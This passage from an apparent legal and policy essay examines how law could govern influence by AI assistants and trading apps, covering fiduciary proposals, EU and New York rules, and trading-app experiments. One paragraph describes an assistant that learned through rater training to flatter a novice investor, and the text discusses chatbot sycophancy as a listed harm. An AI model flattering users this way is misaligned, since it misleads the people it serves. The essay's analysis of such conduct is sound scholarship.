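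The line is also hard to draw. Suppose a user asks an assistant to search for hotels and return the best three. The user has delegated the search but not the booking. If delegated search counts, the duty covers many ordinary chatbots, since they routinely look things up. If it doesn't, a company could avoid the duty by having its agent do everything except the final step.

### Trust that a company cultivates

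Two other proposals from 2026 would cover a chatbot that only talks. Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, partly accepts the critics' view of digital platforms, arguing that the information fiduciary proposal failed because platforms lack a defined purpose, meaningful delegation from users, and vulnerability based on trust. AI systems differ, on this view, because companies market them as advisors, therapists and companions, and so cultivate the trust that fiduciary law has always required.

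Whether a duty arises would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. Cases range from systems that a company deliberately sells as fiduciaries to systems to which users attribute an authority that the software never claimed. A chatbot could even create the duty through its own words, for example by telling a worried saver, "You can trust me to look after your interests." The deployer would be responsible because it put the chatbot in front of the saver, and it could not use standard terms of service to avoid that responsibility.

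Marks thinks courts can begin this work without new legislation, while the Stanford brief argues that they probably won't. They disagree partly because they rely on different law. The brief starts from agency law, which requires control, while Marks starts from how courts recognise relationships of trust, which depends on the facts of each case. American courts have found fiduciary duties where a broker had a relationship of trust and confidence with a customer, which supports Marks. But courts act only when someone sues, and a person whom an assistant has quietly steered may not know they have a reason to sue.

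In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) calls for "fiduciary design" and argues that companies take on duties when they design an assistant to seem human and behave like an advisor. The assistant would have to act in good faith for the user, which includes handling conflicts of interest. If payday lenders funded a platform, for example, its assistant would have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans. If a conflict were harmful enough, the assistant might decline to answer. A company could still try to increase engagement, but not at the expense of the user's best interests.

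Erickson therefore relies more on disclosure than the Stanford brief does, and more on appearance than Marks does. If a broker dropped the friendly voice and showed the same slanted list in a plain table, Erickson's reason for a duty would be weaker, though customers might follow the list just as often. Under Marks's test, the broker's marketing and its customers' reliance could still count toward a duty.

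Erickson also considers whether a loyal assistant would be overbearing. If someone asks for the best vape, an assistant that cared only about health might refuse to help. Erickson thinks a loyal assistant should act like an advisor, warning about risks while respecting the person's choice, but admits that deciding which harms to prevent will need careful judgment in each context.

### The AI AGENT Act

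US Senator Mark Warner has put some of these duties into a bill, the AI AGENT Act. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee when the firm wrote.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026, June draft) is largely about competition. It would let people send AI agents of their choice to large online platforms to shop, post or manage their accounts, and would stop the platforms from favouring their own agents. In return, the agents would have to meet certain duties. An agent could not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user", causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent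 person and keep records of what it did. It could not use the person's data for advertising, and no contract or consent could waive any of these duties.

The ban on foreseeable harm would apply even if nobody profits, so the draft covers more than conflicts of interest. The wording on self-dealing is odd because software can't benefit from anything. A court would have to read "the custodial user agent", the draft's term for the software, as including the company that runs it. The draft would require that company to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the FTC could remove it from a register of approved providers or seek penalties. In setting a fine, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, which partly addresses the problem that each person's loss is small.

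Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't say who pays when an agent makes a mistake. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may end up with a far more expensive room than expected. The firm also expects sellers to start trying to influence agents instead of people. A seller's slanted description could mislead even an entirely loyal agent.

The draft covers only software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on their behalf, so, like the Stanford proposal, it leaves out a chatbot that only talks. A large platform must have more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Robinhood has roughly 29 million, so an agent trading there would fall outside the draft's duties.

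### What the three triggers catch and miss

A conflict of interest is usually the easiest trigger to establish. A broker knows which funds earn it more, and a referral fee appears in its accounts. This trigger also doesn't require an endorsement, so it can cover options listed in a particular order without comment, which no customer would recognise as advice. CIRO's conflict rules and the SEC's abandoned proposal both relied on this feature. But almost every seller gains when someone buys, so a regulator still has to ask whether the conflict changed what customers saw.

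Trust is much harder to establish. Two customers can read the same list from a broker, one as help from a friend and the other as an advert. If the duty depended on each customer's state of mind, the broker would owe it to only one of them and wouldn't know which. Judging the broker by how it invited trust avoids much of this problem. But Richards and Hartzog think most websites and apps invite trust most of the time. If they are right, a duty triggered this way would exclude few of the products that influence people online.

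They defend the vagueness of their standard by comparing it to negligence, which courts have clarified case by case. They add that companies unsure of the limit will keep a safer distance from it. That caution is welcome if a company gives up a slanted ranking, but Canadian dealers said a vague test also made them hold back useful facts. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, by Richards, Hartzog and Francis, offers a model statute that adds specific duties to the general rule. These would give companies clearer notice, at least for the practices lawmakers think to include.

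In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) suggest that designers work out the system's context, identify the people it serves and assess those people's best interests, then build the system to be loyal and careful. Even identifying whom it serves can be difficult. For example, a broker's assistant is supposed to serve the customer, but the broker pays for it and writes its instructions.

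A duty of loyalty does little to address harm that benefits nobody. An assistant might favour famous companies because its training text mentioned them often, or give a wrong fee because it misread a table. These are failures of care, which Marks, Balkin and Warner's draft could cover within the relationships they recognise, since all three include a duty of care. The Stanford brief concentrates on loyalty, but it also requires consent before high-stakes actions, which would give some users a chance to catch a mistake.

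### The savings example under a relationship rule

The broker's conflict of interest is clear, so a duty triggered by conflict would apply to the list and the one-sided caveats. If the firm had designed the pre-filled $10,000, the message about the price rise and the closing question to increase trading, the duty would apply to them too. The firm could not defend itself by saying it never recommended a fund.

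If trust triggers the duty, whether a broker owes one depends on how it presents the assistant. Under Marks's test, a broker that advertises "a personal guide to your money" would probably owe a duty, while one that offers a simple fund search might not. Robinhood's comparison of an agent's suggestion to an answer from a friend wouldn't do much to help it avoid a duty, because people tend to trust their friends.

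The Stanford proposal probably wouldn't cover the original conversation, because the user taps the fund and submits the order. It would apply if the user wrote, "Put the money in whichever fund is best", and let the assistant place the trade. The broker would then have to disclose its interest, obtain consent and avoid steering that materially undermines the user's interests. The difference in fees could be material even though it is only $70 in the first year. If both funds earned 5% a year before fees, the user would have about $3,300 less after 20 years in the more expensive one.

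In the variant, where an outside company's fund comes first by accident, a duty that depends on a conflict of interest would not apply. A duty based on trust or delegation still could, but the user would have to show carelessness instead of disloyalty, for example that the broker never compared the fees, or that it noticed the problem and kept the order. A user who neither trusted the assistant nor delegated anything to it would have no claim under these proposals.

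The outside company might later pay the broker to keep its fund on top. Nothing on the screen would change, but the broker would now have a conflict of interest. If the broker was also a fiduciary, the company could be liable too, because, as Solove notes, American law can hold outsiders responsible for knowingly helping a fiduciary betray someone's trust.

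## Duties triggered by manipulative methods or listed features

A fiduciary's duties depend on the company's relationship with the user. Under another approach, duties depend on how the influence works, whatever the relationship. People who take this approach think most influence is permissible, even when it is effective and self-interested. A shop can put its own brand at eye level, and a charity can print a photograph of a hungry child on its leaflets. Only certain methods are wrong, such as lying about how many items are left in stock.

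This approach does not restrict ordinary persuasion, and it does not require proof that the user trusted the company or that the company had a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept a version of it, since both tell their models not to manipulate people. But the rule needs a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

### Three accounts of manipulation

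*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion gives a person reasons and coercion takes away their options, but the person can see both happening. Because manipulation is hidden, they have no chance to resist it.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Cass Sunstein calls an effort to influence people manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation. On this account, manipulation doesn't require secrecy and comes in degrees, and a lot depends on what counts as sufficient.

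In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can be faulty. For example, a belief should fit the evidence, and fear should fit the danger. On his account, a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions faulty by the manipulator's own standards. Frightening a friend about a danger is therefore manipulation if you think the danger is imaginary, but not if you think it is real.

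Suppose a brokerage app asks a customer five times a day, "Your watchlist is moving. Trade now?" The customer can see that the app is pushing for a trade, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would not count this as manipulation unless something about it was hidden, such as software timing the messages for when the customer was most restless. Sunstein's definition probably covers the messages, because the fifth one adds no reason to trade and can only wear the customer down. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the firm is trying to create more urgency than it thinks the news deserves.

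Suppose the order form has the cheapest suitable fund already selected, and most customers never notice that they could pick another. The default exploits inertia unnoticed, so it looks like manipulation on the first account, even though it saves people money. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that a selection printed on the form is not really hidden. The default also bypasses reflection, although Sunstein could say that people don't need to reflect on everything. For Noggle, it is not manipulation as long as the firm believes the customer has most reason to choose the cheap fund. That seems right, but a regulator can test whether customers noticed a default much more easily than it can find out what a firm believed.

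In a third case, an assistant tells a novice, "You clearly have an eye for stocks." Nobody at the developer wanted it to flatter users, but it learned to because people rated flattering replies more highly during training. The praise exploits vanity, discourages second thoughts and leaves the novice with a false belief, so it has features relevant to all three accounts. But all three describe something a person does on purpose. The first requires someone to target a weakness, Sunstein's requires an effort to influence, and Noggle's requires the manipulator to want someone to fall short of a standard.

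The accounts could cover the flattery if they defined manipulation by how an output works on people, similar to Ayres and Balkin's objective standard. But part of their explanation of why manipulation is wrong, that one person is using another, would then no longer apply. A lawmaker may be able to accept that, since the novice needs protection from the effect either way.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

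The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. The ban applies only if an AI system meets all four conditions in Article 5(1)(a). A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) sets out how the European Commission interprets the conditions, but the courts are not bound by it.

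The first condition is that the system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". An assistant's replies are text that people read, so the second kind will usually matter more. The guidelines don't require a human to have intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude accidents. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from a training process that rewards it for pleasing people. On that reading, flattery that nobody intended could meet the condition.

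The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. Either is enough, so a company can't defend itself just by saying it didn't intend the distortion. The guidelines interpret "material distortion" in line with EU consumer law.

Third, the distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An investigator therefore needs a baseline for what people would have chosen otherwise. If 40% of users buy the first fund on a list, that proves little unless the investigator also knows how many would buy it if it were listed lower. The firm may have this figure from its own A/B tests, but an outsider usually won't.

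Finally, the decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. The harm doesn't have to be intentional. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

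Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. Again, the system must materially distort behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. A lending assistant that picks out people in severe debt and pushes them towards ruinous loans might fall under this ban.

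These conditions protect ordinary persuasion well, but they also make the ban hard to enforce. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that only the user and the company can see a chatbot's conversation, whereas researchers can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows users. An outside auditor may have to ask users to donate their conversations. Even then, a single transcript can show a suspicious technique, but not what the user would have done without it.

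### From Article 25 to the Digital Fairness Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, prohibits platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The prohibition applies whether or not the interface causes significant harm. It is aimed at "dark patterns", interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices.

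Article 25 of the DSA applies much more narrowly than its wording suggests. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection. The DSA defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, such as a social network or marketplace. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fit that definition, and neither does a broker's own app. CCDH (2026), a group that campaigns against online harms, has asked the EU to clarify that the DSA's rules apply to all chatbots. It also wants the largest standalone chatbots designated as search engines, but that alone would not bring them under Article 25, which covers only platforms.

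The European Commission proposed a broader rule, the *Digital Fairness Act*, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly. Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a text, and companies would have 12 months to comply after it entered into force.

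Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any trader's online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The second half of this test concerns effects, so a design could break the rule without using a manipulative method. The DSA Observatory (2026) had proposed going further by widening the law's definition of "commercial practices" to include all influences and designs a consumer meets online, which is close to the "any influence" trigger.

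The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would always be illegal. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives examples such as false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could extend the list without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but think it should cover the whole blacklist of unfair practices, including the older, offline ones. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far the Commission may extend bans on its own authority.

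The proposal mostly requires that users be able to turn engagement features off. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so an unfair tactic that an assistant uses to keep someone chatting could break the law even if the person buys nothing.

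Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered having companies disable such features by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Leaving the features on by default will probably matter more than offering the switch, since many people never change a default.

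### New York's list of features

New York has gone further in listing the features that trigger duties. Its legislature passed a bill on chatbots and minors in June 2026, with a unanimous vote in the Assembly, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

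The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) restricts twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Two of them mainly concern harmful content, namely sexual material and outputs that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. Another covers encouraging a child to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid professional help, which will often amount to advice. The remaining nine deal at least partly with influence short of advice:

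- Suggesting that the system is human, alive or has feelings.
- Deceiving minors about its mechanical nature.
- Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure.
- Presenting outputs as the system's personal opinions or emotional appeals.
- Flattery or sycophancy.
- Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond answering a prompt.
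- Using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.
- Optimising engagement in a way that overrides the system's safety guardrails.
- Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation.

The word "companion" is misleading here, because the statute applies to any generative AI system that people use through ordinary language and that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". It therefore covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whoever provides the system to the user is responsible, including a company that puts another developer's model in its own app.

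Three kinds of system are exempt: those a business uses internally, assistants that handle customer service or only give information about a business's products, and tools made solely for research, technical help or efficiency. The second and third kinds are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. A homework tutor that will also chat about a bad day at school would probably lose the third exemption.

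The law also affects adults, because a provider must give users the children's version, without the restricted features, until it has used an approved method to determine that they are not minors. The provider can accept a user's claim to be under 18 without checking it, but not a claim to be an adult.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation without proving intent or harm to a child. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to strict liability for conduct that isn't deceptive. It was commenting on an earlier version of the bill that also let individuals sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the later version, which addresses part of the complaint about litigation but not the complaint about strict liability.

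### Duties of care toward young users

Other laws and proposals rely more on general duties. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, made heavy use of notices and required operators to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. According to Brinsa, the state's new law, SB 1119, generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits. A Californian operator whose chatbot flatters a child can defend itself by citing the tests it ran and the problems it fixed. The New York statute provides no such defence, and Brinsa notes that one bad output might violate it.

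The EU's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, falls between regulating manipulative methods and regulating listed features. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that it would cover companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and assess the risks before release. Roeingh's example is a chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless, but months of them might leave the child dependent on the chatbot. A duty to assess risks over time suits this kind of harm better than a ban on individual outputs, although companies would have to predict when attachment becomes dependency.

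Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that if minors can access a platform, the DSA already requires it to protect their privacy, safety and security. But like Article 25, this duty may not apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot may not count as a platform.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a US federal duty of care. Chatbot companies would have to prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test their products for those harms and publish the results. The policy group points out that no federal law specifically requires such testing, and that companies can quietly drop their voluntary commitments. The user's age and foreseeable harm would together trigger this duty, so nobody would have to decide whether a feature was manipulative.

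Members of Congress have proposed several other approaches. The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design, parental settings and independent audits. A House bill would make developers disable harmful features for minors and regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026). A Senate bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, *To require the creation of family accounts for children*, relies more on parents and would require their verifiable consent before teenagers could use chatbots. Consent helps parents decide whether a child uses a chatbot, but it does little about how the chatbot then influences the child.

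### General bans and lists compared

The best argument for lists is that general bans have already been tried for a long time. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that EU consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but says that requiring regulators to prove unfairness case by case has not stopped it from spreading. With a list, a regulator only has to show that a company used a listed feature, such as a pre-ticked box. Companies benefit too, because a designer can check a screen against ten named patterns more easily than against the word "manipulate".

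However, the listed features can themselves be vague. New York's twelve-hour limit on using personal information is fairly precise, although Brinsa notes that the statute never defines a "session". "Flattery or sycophancy" is about as vague as "manipulation". Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or prohibited flattery. When a law names a feature, the regulator doesn't have to prove harm, but someone still has to decide whether the feature was present.

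Precise items can also cover behavior that nobody wants to ban. In another of the think tank's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The New York law may bar the chatbot from using its memory of the allergy to warn the child. The KIDS Act would restrict memory too, but it has an exception for safety. New York could add a similar exception, so this is more an objection to careless drafting than to lists in general. Tech:NYC, an industry group that includes Google and Meta, worries more broadly that companies will restrict tutoring and coding tools to comply with the law.

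Lists also go out of date. A company that can't use a fake countdown may find another way to create urgency, and the legislature may take years to respond. Both New York and the Commission try to solve this by letting officials add items. But the New York attorney general can add only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, so covering a new way of slanting product lists would usually require a new law.

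A general ban covers new methods better than a list does, and it lets regulators and courts consider the context in which a company used them. But it also creates more uncertainty for companies and more work for whoever has to prove a case. The two approaches can be combined, as in EU consumer law, which lists practices that are almost always wrong and applies a general rule to the rest. How well this protects people depends heavily on what the general rule requires. For instance, the AI Act's requirement of significant harm could leave out most small losses.

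### The savings example under a ban and a list

Suppose the broker with the slanted list of funds served customers in the EU. The missing caveats would be the most promising basis for applying Article 5(1)(a). If the firm told its assistant to warn only about rival funds, that looks like a deceptive technique and plausibly impairs customers' ability to make an informed decision. But a user who picks the expensive fund loses about $70 in the first year, or roughly $3,300 over 20 years. A regulator might struggle to call that significant harm to one person, and would have a better case if it could add up the losses of all the firm's customers.

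By contrast, the $10,000 in the order form could cause serious harm to someone who invests their rent money and loses it, but a visible number on a form is hardly subliminal or deceptive. If ordinary app code fills in the number, the form may not be part of an AI system. The message about the price rise is true and open, and the closing question looks like a normal offer of help. No single feature clearly meets all four conditions.

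The Digital Fairness Act would be easier to use if the EU adopted it as proposed, because Article 10 does not require significant harm and would apply to ordinary app code as well as to AI. The lopsided caveats would probably violate Article 10. The pre-filled amount resembles a pre-ticked add-on, but the user came to invest and the app added no extra product, so a regulator would more likely have to rely on the general ban. Article 17 would cover the closing question only if the firm had designed it to encourage compulsive use or should have foreseen that effect. Member states could also keep their own stricter rules for financial services.

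Article 5(1)(a) almost certainly doesn't cover the variant in which an outside company's fund comes first by accident. Even if the manipulation need not be intended, an unexplained ordering is hardly a manipulative technique. Article 10's effects test might cover it if a regulator could show that the order materially distorted what people bought.

New York's list would do almost nothing in either version. An adult user could get the unrestricted assistant after an age check, and the broker could avoid the law with an assistant that discusses only the broker's own products. That exemption makes sense for a shop's help desk, but here it favours an assistant that can't discuss the user's rent or debts over one that can.

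Suppose instead that a 17-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question. The chatbot could present the same slanted list, because none of the twelve categories covers the order of funds, missing caveats or a pre-filled amount. But if the teenager then asked "Which would you pick?", the chatbot could not answer "I'd pick the first one", because the law restricts outputs framed as personal opinions.

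## Evidence from trading apps

New York's list of features and the UK's Consumer Duty are both based on the assumption that a company can change what people do without advising them. Trading apps are a good test of this because regulators have run randomised experiments on their features and brokers record every trade.

There is good evidence that some features of trading apps change what investors do. There is much less evidence that these features lower investors' returns, and very little about whether they work against what investors themselves want. Critics of the apps tend to make these three claims without distinguishing them.

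### Notifications and prizes in the UK

Gathergood and colleagues ran the largest of the regulators' experiments for the FCA. In the experiment, 9,140 people in the UK, about half of them users of trading apps, traded in a mock app for five minutes. Each started with 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, to divide among six companies' shares and three funds, some much riskier than others. Participants kept whatever they made. Each minute stood for a year, and every investment had the same expected growth of 4% a year.

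After the initial choice, each trade carried a 2% fee. Participants could also switch to another screen and earn 1p for each short string of letters and numbers they copied correctly. Since prices were unpredictable and trading cost money, the best strategy was to invest everything at the start, never trade again and spend the five minutes copying strings.

The researchers randomly gave each person either a plain app or an app with one added feature:

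- Push notifications about price movements popped up every 15 seconds, even during the copying task. People who received them made 11% more trades, or about 1.5 on top of the plain app's average of 13.6.
- Points gave people a better chance of winning a £10 prize, and each purchase had a 70% chance of earning some. People offered points made 12% more trades.
- Prices flashed red or green as they changed. This had no statistically significant effect on the number of trades.
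- A leaderboard compared people's returns with those of top traders. It had no significant effect on the number of trades either, although people bought 6% more shares.

None of these features endorsed an investment, so the increases are fairly clean evidence that design can change trading without advice.

No feature made people's final portfolios significantly riskier, but notifications and points did increase the share of trades in the riskiest investments. That share was 36% with the plain app, and the two features raised it by 3.5 and 2 percentage points respectively. People with these features seem to have both bought and sold more of the riskiest investments, and so ended up holding about as much of them as everyone else. The notifications never mentioned the low-risk funds, which may partly explain their effect, but the points did not favour any particular investment.

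No feature significantly changed trading returns, but the experiment was far too small to detect the loss expected from its fees. Each extra trade lowered a person's return by about 0.1 percentage points, so the notifications should have lowered returns by roughly 0.15 points. Returns varied so much from person to person that a comparison between two groups of about 1,800 people has a margin of error of nearly two points.

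The features had a clearer effect on earnings. With each of the four, people copied 8% to 25% fewer strings. At 1p a string, they lost about 1p to 4p, much more than one or two extra trades would have cost them. Counting only trades would have made flashing prices look harmless. People also spent more time in the app, but no feature led them to open the information on risk and past performance more often, and with flashing prices they opened it 10% less.

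Some groups reacted more strongly than others. Flashing prices and the leaderboard increased trading more among people with low financial literacy, defined as answering at most one of three basic questions correctly. Notifications and points affected women more than men. People under 35 ended up with riskier portfolios under every feature except flashing prices.

These differences matter because trading apps attract many young and inexperienced investors, but the evidence for them is less certain than the main results. Only 13% of the sample had low financial literacy, or about 240 people for each version of the app. The researchers also made many comparisons between groups, and a few of those will look significant by chance.

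### Points and popular stocks in Ontario

The UK researchers took some of their ideas from an earlier Canadian experiment, which the Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) describes. The commission and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, gave 2,430 Canadians $10,000 each in simulated money to trade six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. Participants earned about $1, plus up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance.

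One group earned points for every trade. Someone who traded every stock every week would have made only about eight cents from the points, but people in this group made 39% more trades than people who used a plain platform.

That is more than three times the effect of points in the UK. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that fees may explain the gap, because trades cost money in their experiment and were free in Ontario's. This also matters for interpreting the Canadian result, because a person who trades more to collect points has not obviously made a mistake if trading is free and pays a fraction of a cent.

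Another group saw a list of the three "most actively traded" stocks each week. They didn't trade more often than people on the plain platform, but the listed stocks made up 50% of the value they traded, compared with 44% on the plain platform, a relative increase of 14%. Neither the list nor the points changed how widely people spread their money, although there was little room for a difference with only six stocks on offer.

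The list is the closest match in these experiments to the order of the funds in the savings example. The platform didn't recommend the listed stocks, but people still bought more of them. However, the label also showed people what others were buying, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a prominent position.

### Social feeds, copy trading and leaderboards

In a 2024 follow-up experiment, the Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited*, 3,509 people played a similar game and could earn up to $1.10 depending on their final balance. Each week the researchers chose certain stocks and promoted them in three ways, each to a different group.

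One group saw a feed of posts by invented users, such as "Boodl has been killing it these last few weeks". Another saw the exact trades of a "high performing" user and could copy them by hand. A third saw a table of how many users had bought and sold each stock. Compared with a plain platform, the feed raised the promoted stocks' share of trading by 12% and copy trading raised it by 18%, while the table made no difference.

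Oddly, popularity data had no effect in 2024, although a list of popular stocks had worked in 2022. The Ontario Securities Commission attributes the differences between its 2024 groups to mental effort. Copying a trade takes almost no thought, whereas people who saw the table had to compare the numbers and decide what to do about them. The same explanation fits the 2022 list, where people saw the three most popular stocks already picked out. If this is right, small details of presentation can affect whether information influences people. But the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results and haven't tested it separately.

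The social feed and copy trading are also the two features that most resemble advice. A post that predicts big gains endorses a stock, even if it comes from a stranger and not the platform. The 12% and 18% figures therefore show that people follow other users' endorsements. Notifications, points and the top-traded list are better evidence that design influences choices without any endorsement.

A fourth group saw a leaderboard of weekly returns. The researchers expected it to increase trading, but it reduced trading by 14%, or about 2.5 trades out of 18. People at the top and bottom traded less, while those in the middle traded more. Perhaps the leaders were protecting their position and those at the bottom had given up. But people's trades also helped determine their rank, so this pattern doesn't show that rank changed how much they traded.

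The feed also seemed to reduce trading by 11%, but this result missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set because they were making several comparisons. Copy trading didn't raise the number of trades, even though the user shown traded more than the average participant. People apparently moved their existing trades into the promoted stocks instead of adding new ones.

### Features that push people toward safer choices

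In its third behavioural study of gamification, the use of game-like elements outside games, the Ontario Securities Commission (2026) tested whether it could help investors. According to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, the commission's site for investors, more than 4,000 Canadians invested $10,000 in play money across eight stocks. Some saw a live score for how diversified their portfolio was, and others set diversification goals, earned badges or compared their scores on a leaderboard. All four techniques increased diversification, by 3.5% to 4.5%.

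These gains are small and deserve the same scepticism as the harmful effects. People who spread their play money more evenly when a score rewards it may just be chasing the score, as others chased worthless points. But the study does show that a leaderboard can reward caution as well as high returns.

Broihanne (2023), as summarised by Gathergood and colleagues, found something similar for badges in a French laboratory experiment. Participants received badges with no monetary value for either risky or safe portfolios. They took more risk when the badges rewarded risk and less when they rewarded safety. Confetti and encouraging messages did not change their risk-taking. Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican found that celebratory messages and badges together raised trading volume by 5.2%, and by 12.5% among people who said they liked that kind of design. They measured trading volume rather than risk-taking,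 so their result doesn't conflict with Broihanne's.

### Notifications and lists at real brokers

Brokers' records show what people do with their own savings over months or years. They are harder to interpret than experiments because brokers rarely randomize what each customer sees.

Several studies of such records have findings on notifications similar to those of the UK experiment. Gathergood and colleagues report that Moss, in a 2022 doctoral thesis, found that Robinhood's alerts about price moves of 5% or more increased trading by 25% immediately after customers received them. Some of those customers might have made the same trades later in the week, so the lasting increase could be smaller.

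Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022) found that a large broker's messages about sharp price changes and company earnings dates led customers to trade with more leverage, or borrowed exposure. According to the Ontario Securities Commission, leverage was 19 percentage points higher than in other trades, and the difference was larger for men, younger people and less experienced investors. Because leverage magnifies gains as well as losses, the study shows that customers took more risk but doesn't show that they ended up poorer.

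Brokers send notifications when prices have moved, and the news behind the move would have prompted some trading anyway. The UK experiment avoids this problem because its prices were random and only some people received notifications. The evidence against notifications is stronger than the evidence against any other feature because the laboratory and field results are consistent.

In a laboratory experiment, Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican notified participants whenever a price rose or fell three times in a row, although past changes did not predict future ones. Some participants sensibly ignored the messages. Others sold after rises and bought after falls because they wrongly expected the price to return to its average. The messages were accurate but drew attention to meaningless patterns.

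The evidence on lists of stocks is more divided. According to Gathergood and colleagues, Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz (2022) found that lists of the stocks with the largest recent price changes led Robinhood customers to trade those stocks and earn poorer returns. The Ontario Securities Commission cites an unnamed study of this kind of herding, in which many small investors make the same trades at once. In that study, the stocks that customers bought most heavily each day returned 4.7% less on average over the next 20 days than would normally be expected.

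That is a large loss for less than a month, but the lists may not have caused all of it. A stock appears on a list of big movers because its price has just jumped, and it might have fallen back without the list. Customers could also have found the stock on a forum. Kalda and colleagues (2021) found no effect of "top movers" lists on returns at two German banks. The customers there were 45 on average, with nine years of investing experience. The Ontario Securities Commission suggests that such lists may affect younger and newer investors more.

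A Chinese study is closer to a pure test of how presentation affects choices. Many investors sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen, a habit that tends to reduce returns. The Ontario Securities Commission reports that Frydman and Wang (2020) found this habit became 17% stronger when a trading screen displayed each stock's purchase price more prominently. The screen contained the same information as before, and nobody had recommended selling anything.

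### Losses on UK apps with many features

None of these studies compares whole apps. *Digital Engagement Practices and Financial Assets Trading* found that investors traded more often if their platform sent automatic messages, but this may be because people who like trading choose such platforms. This problem, known as selection, also affects the most detailed study of real customers.

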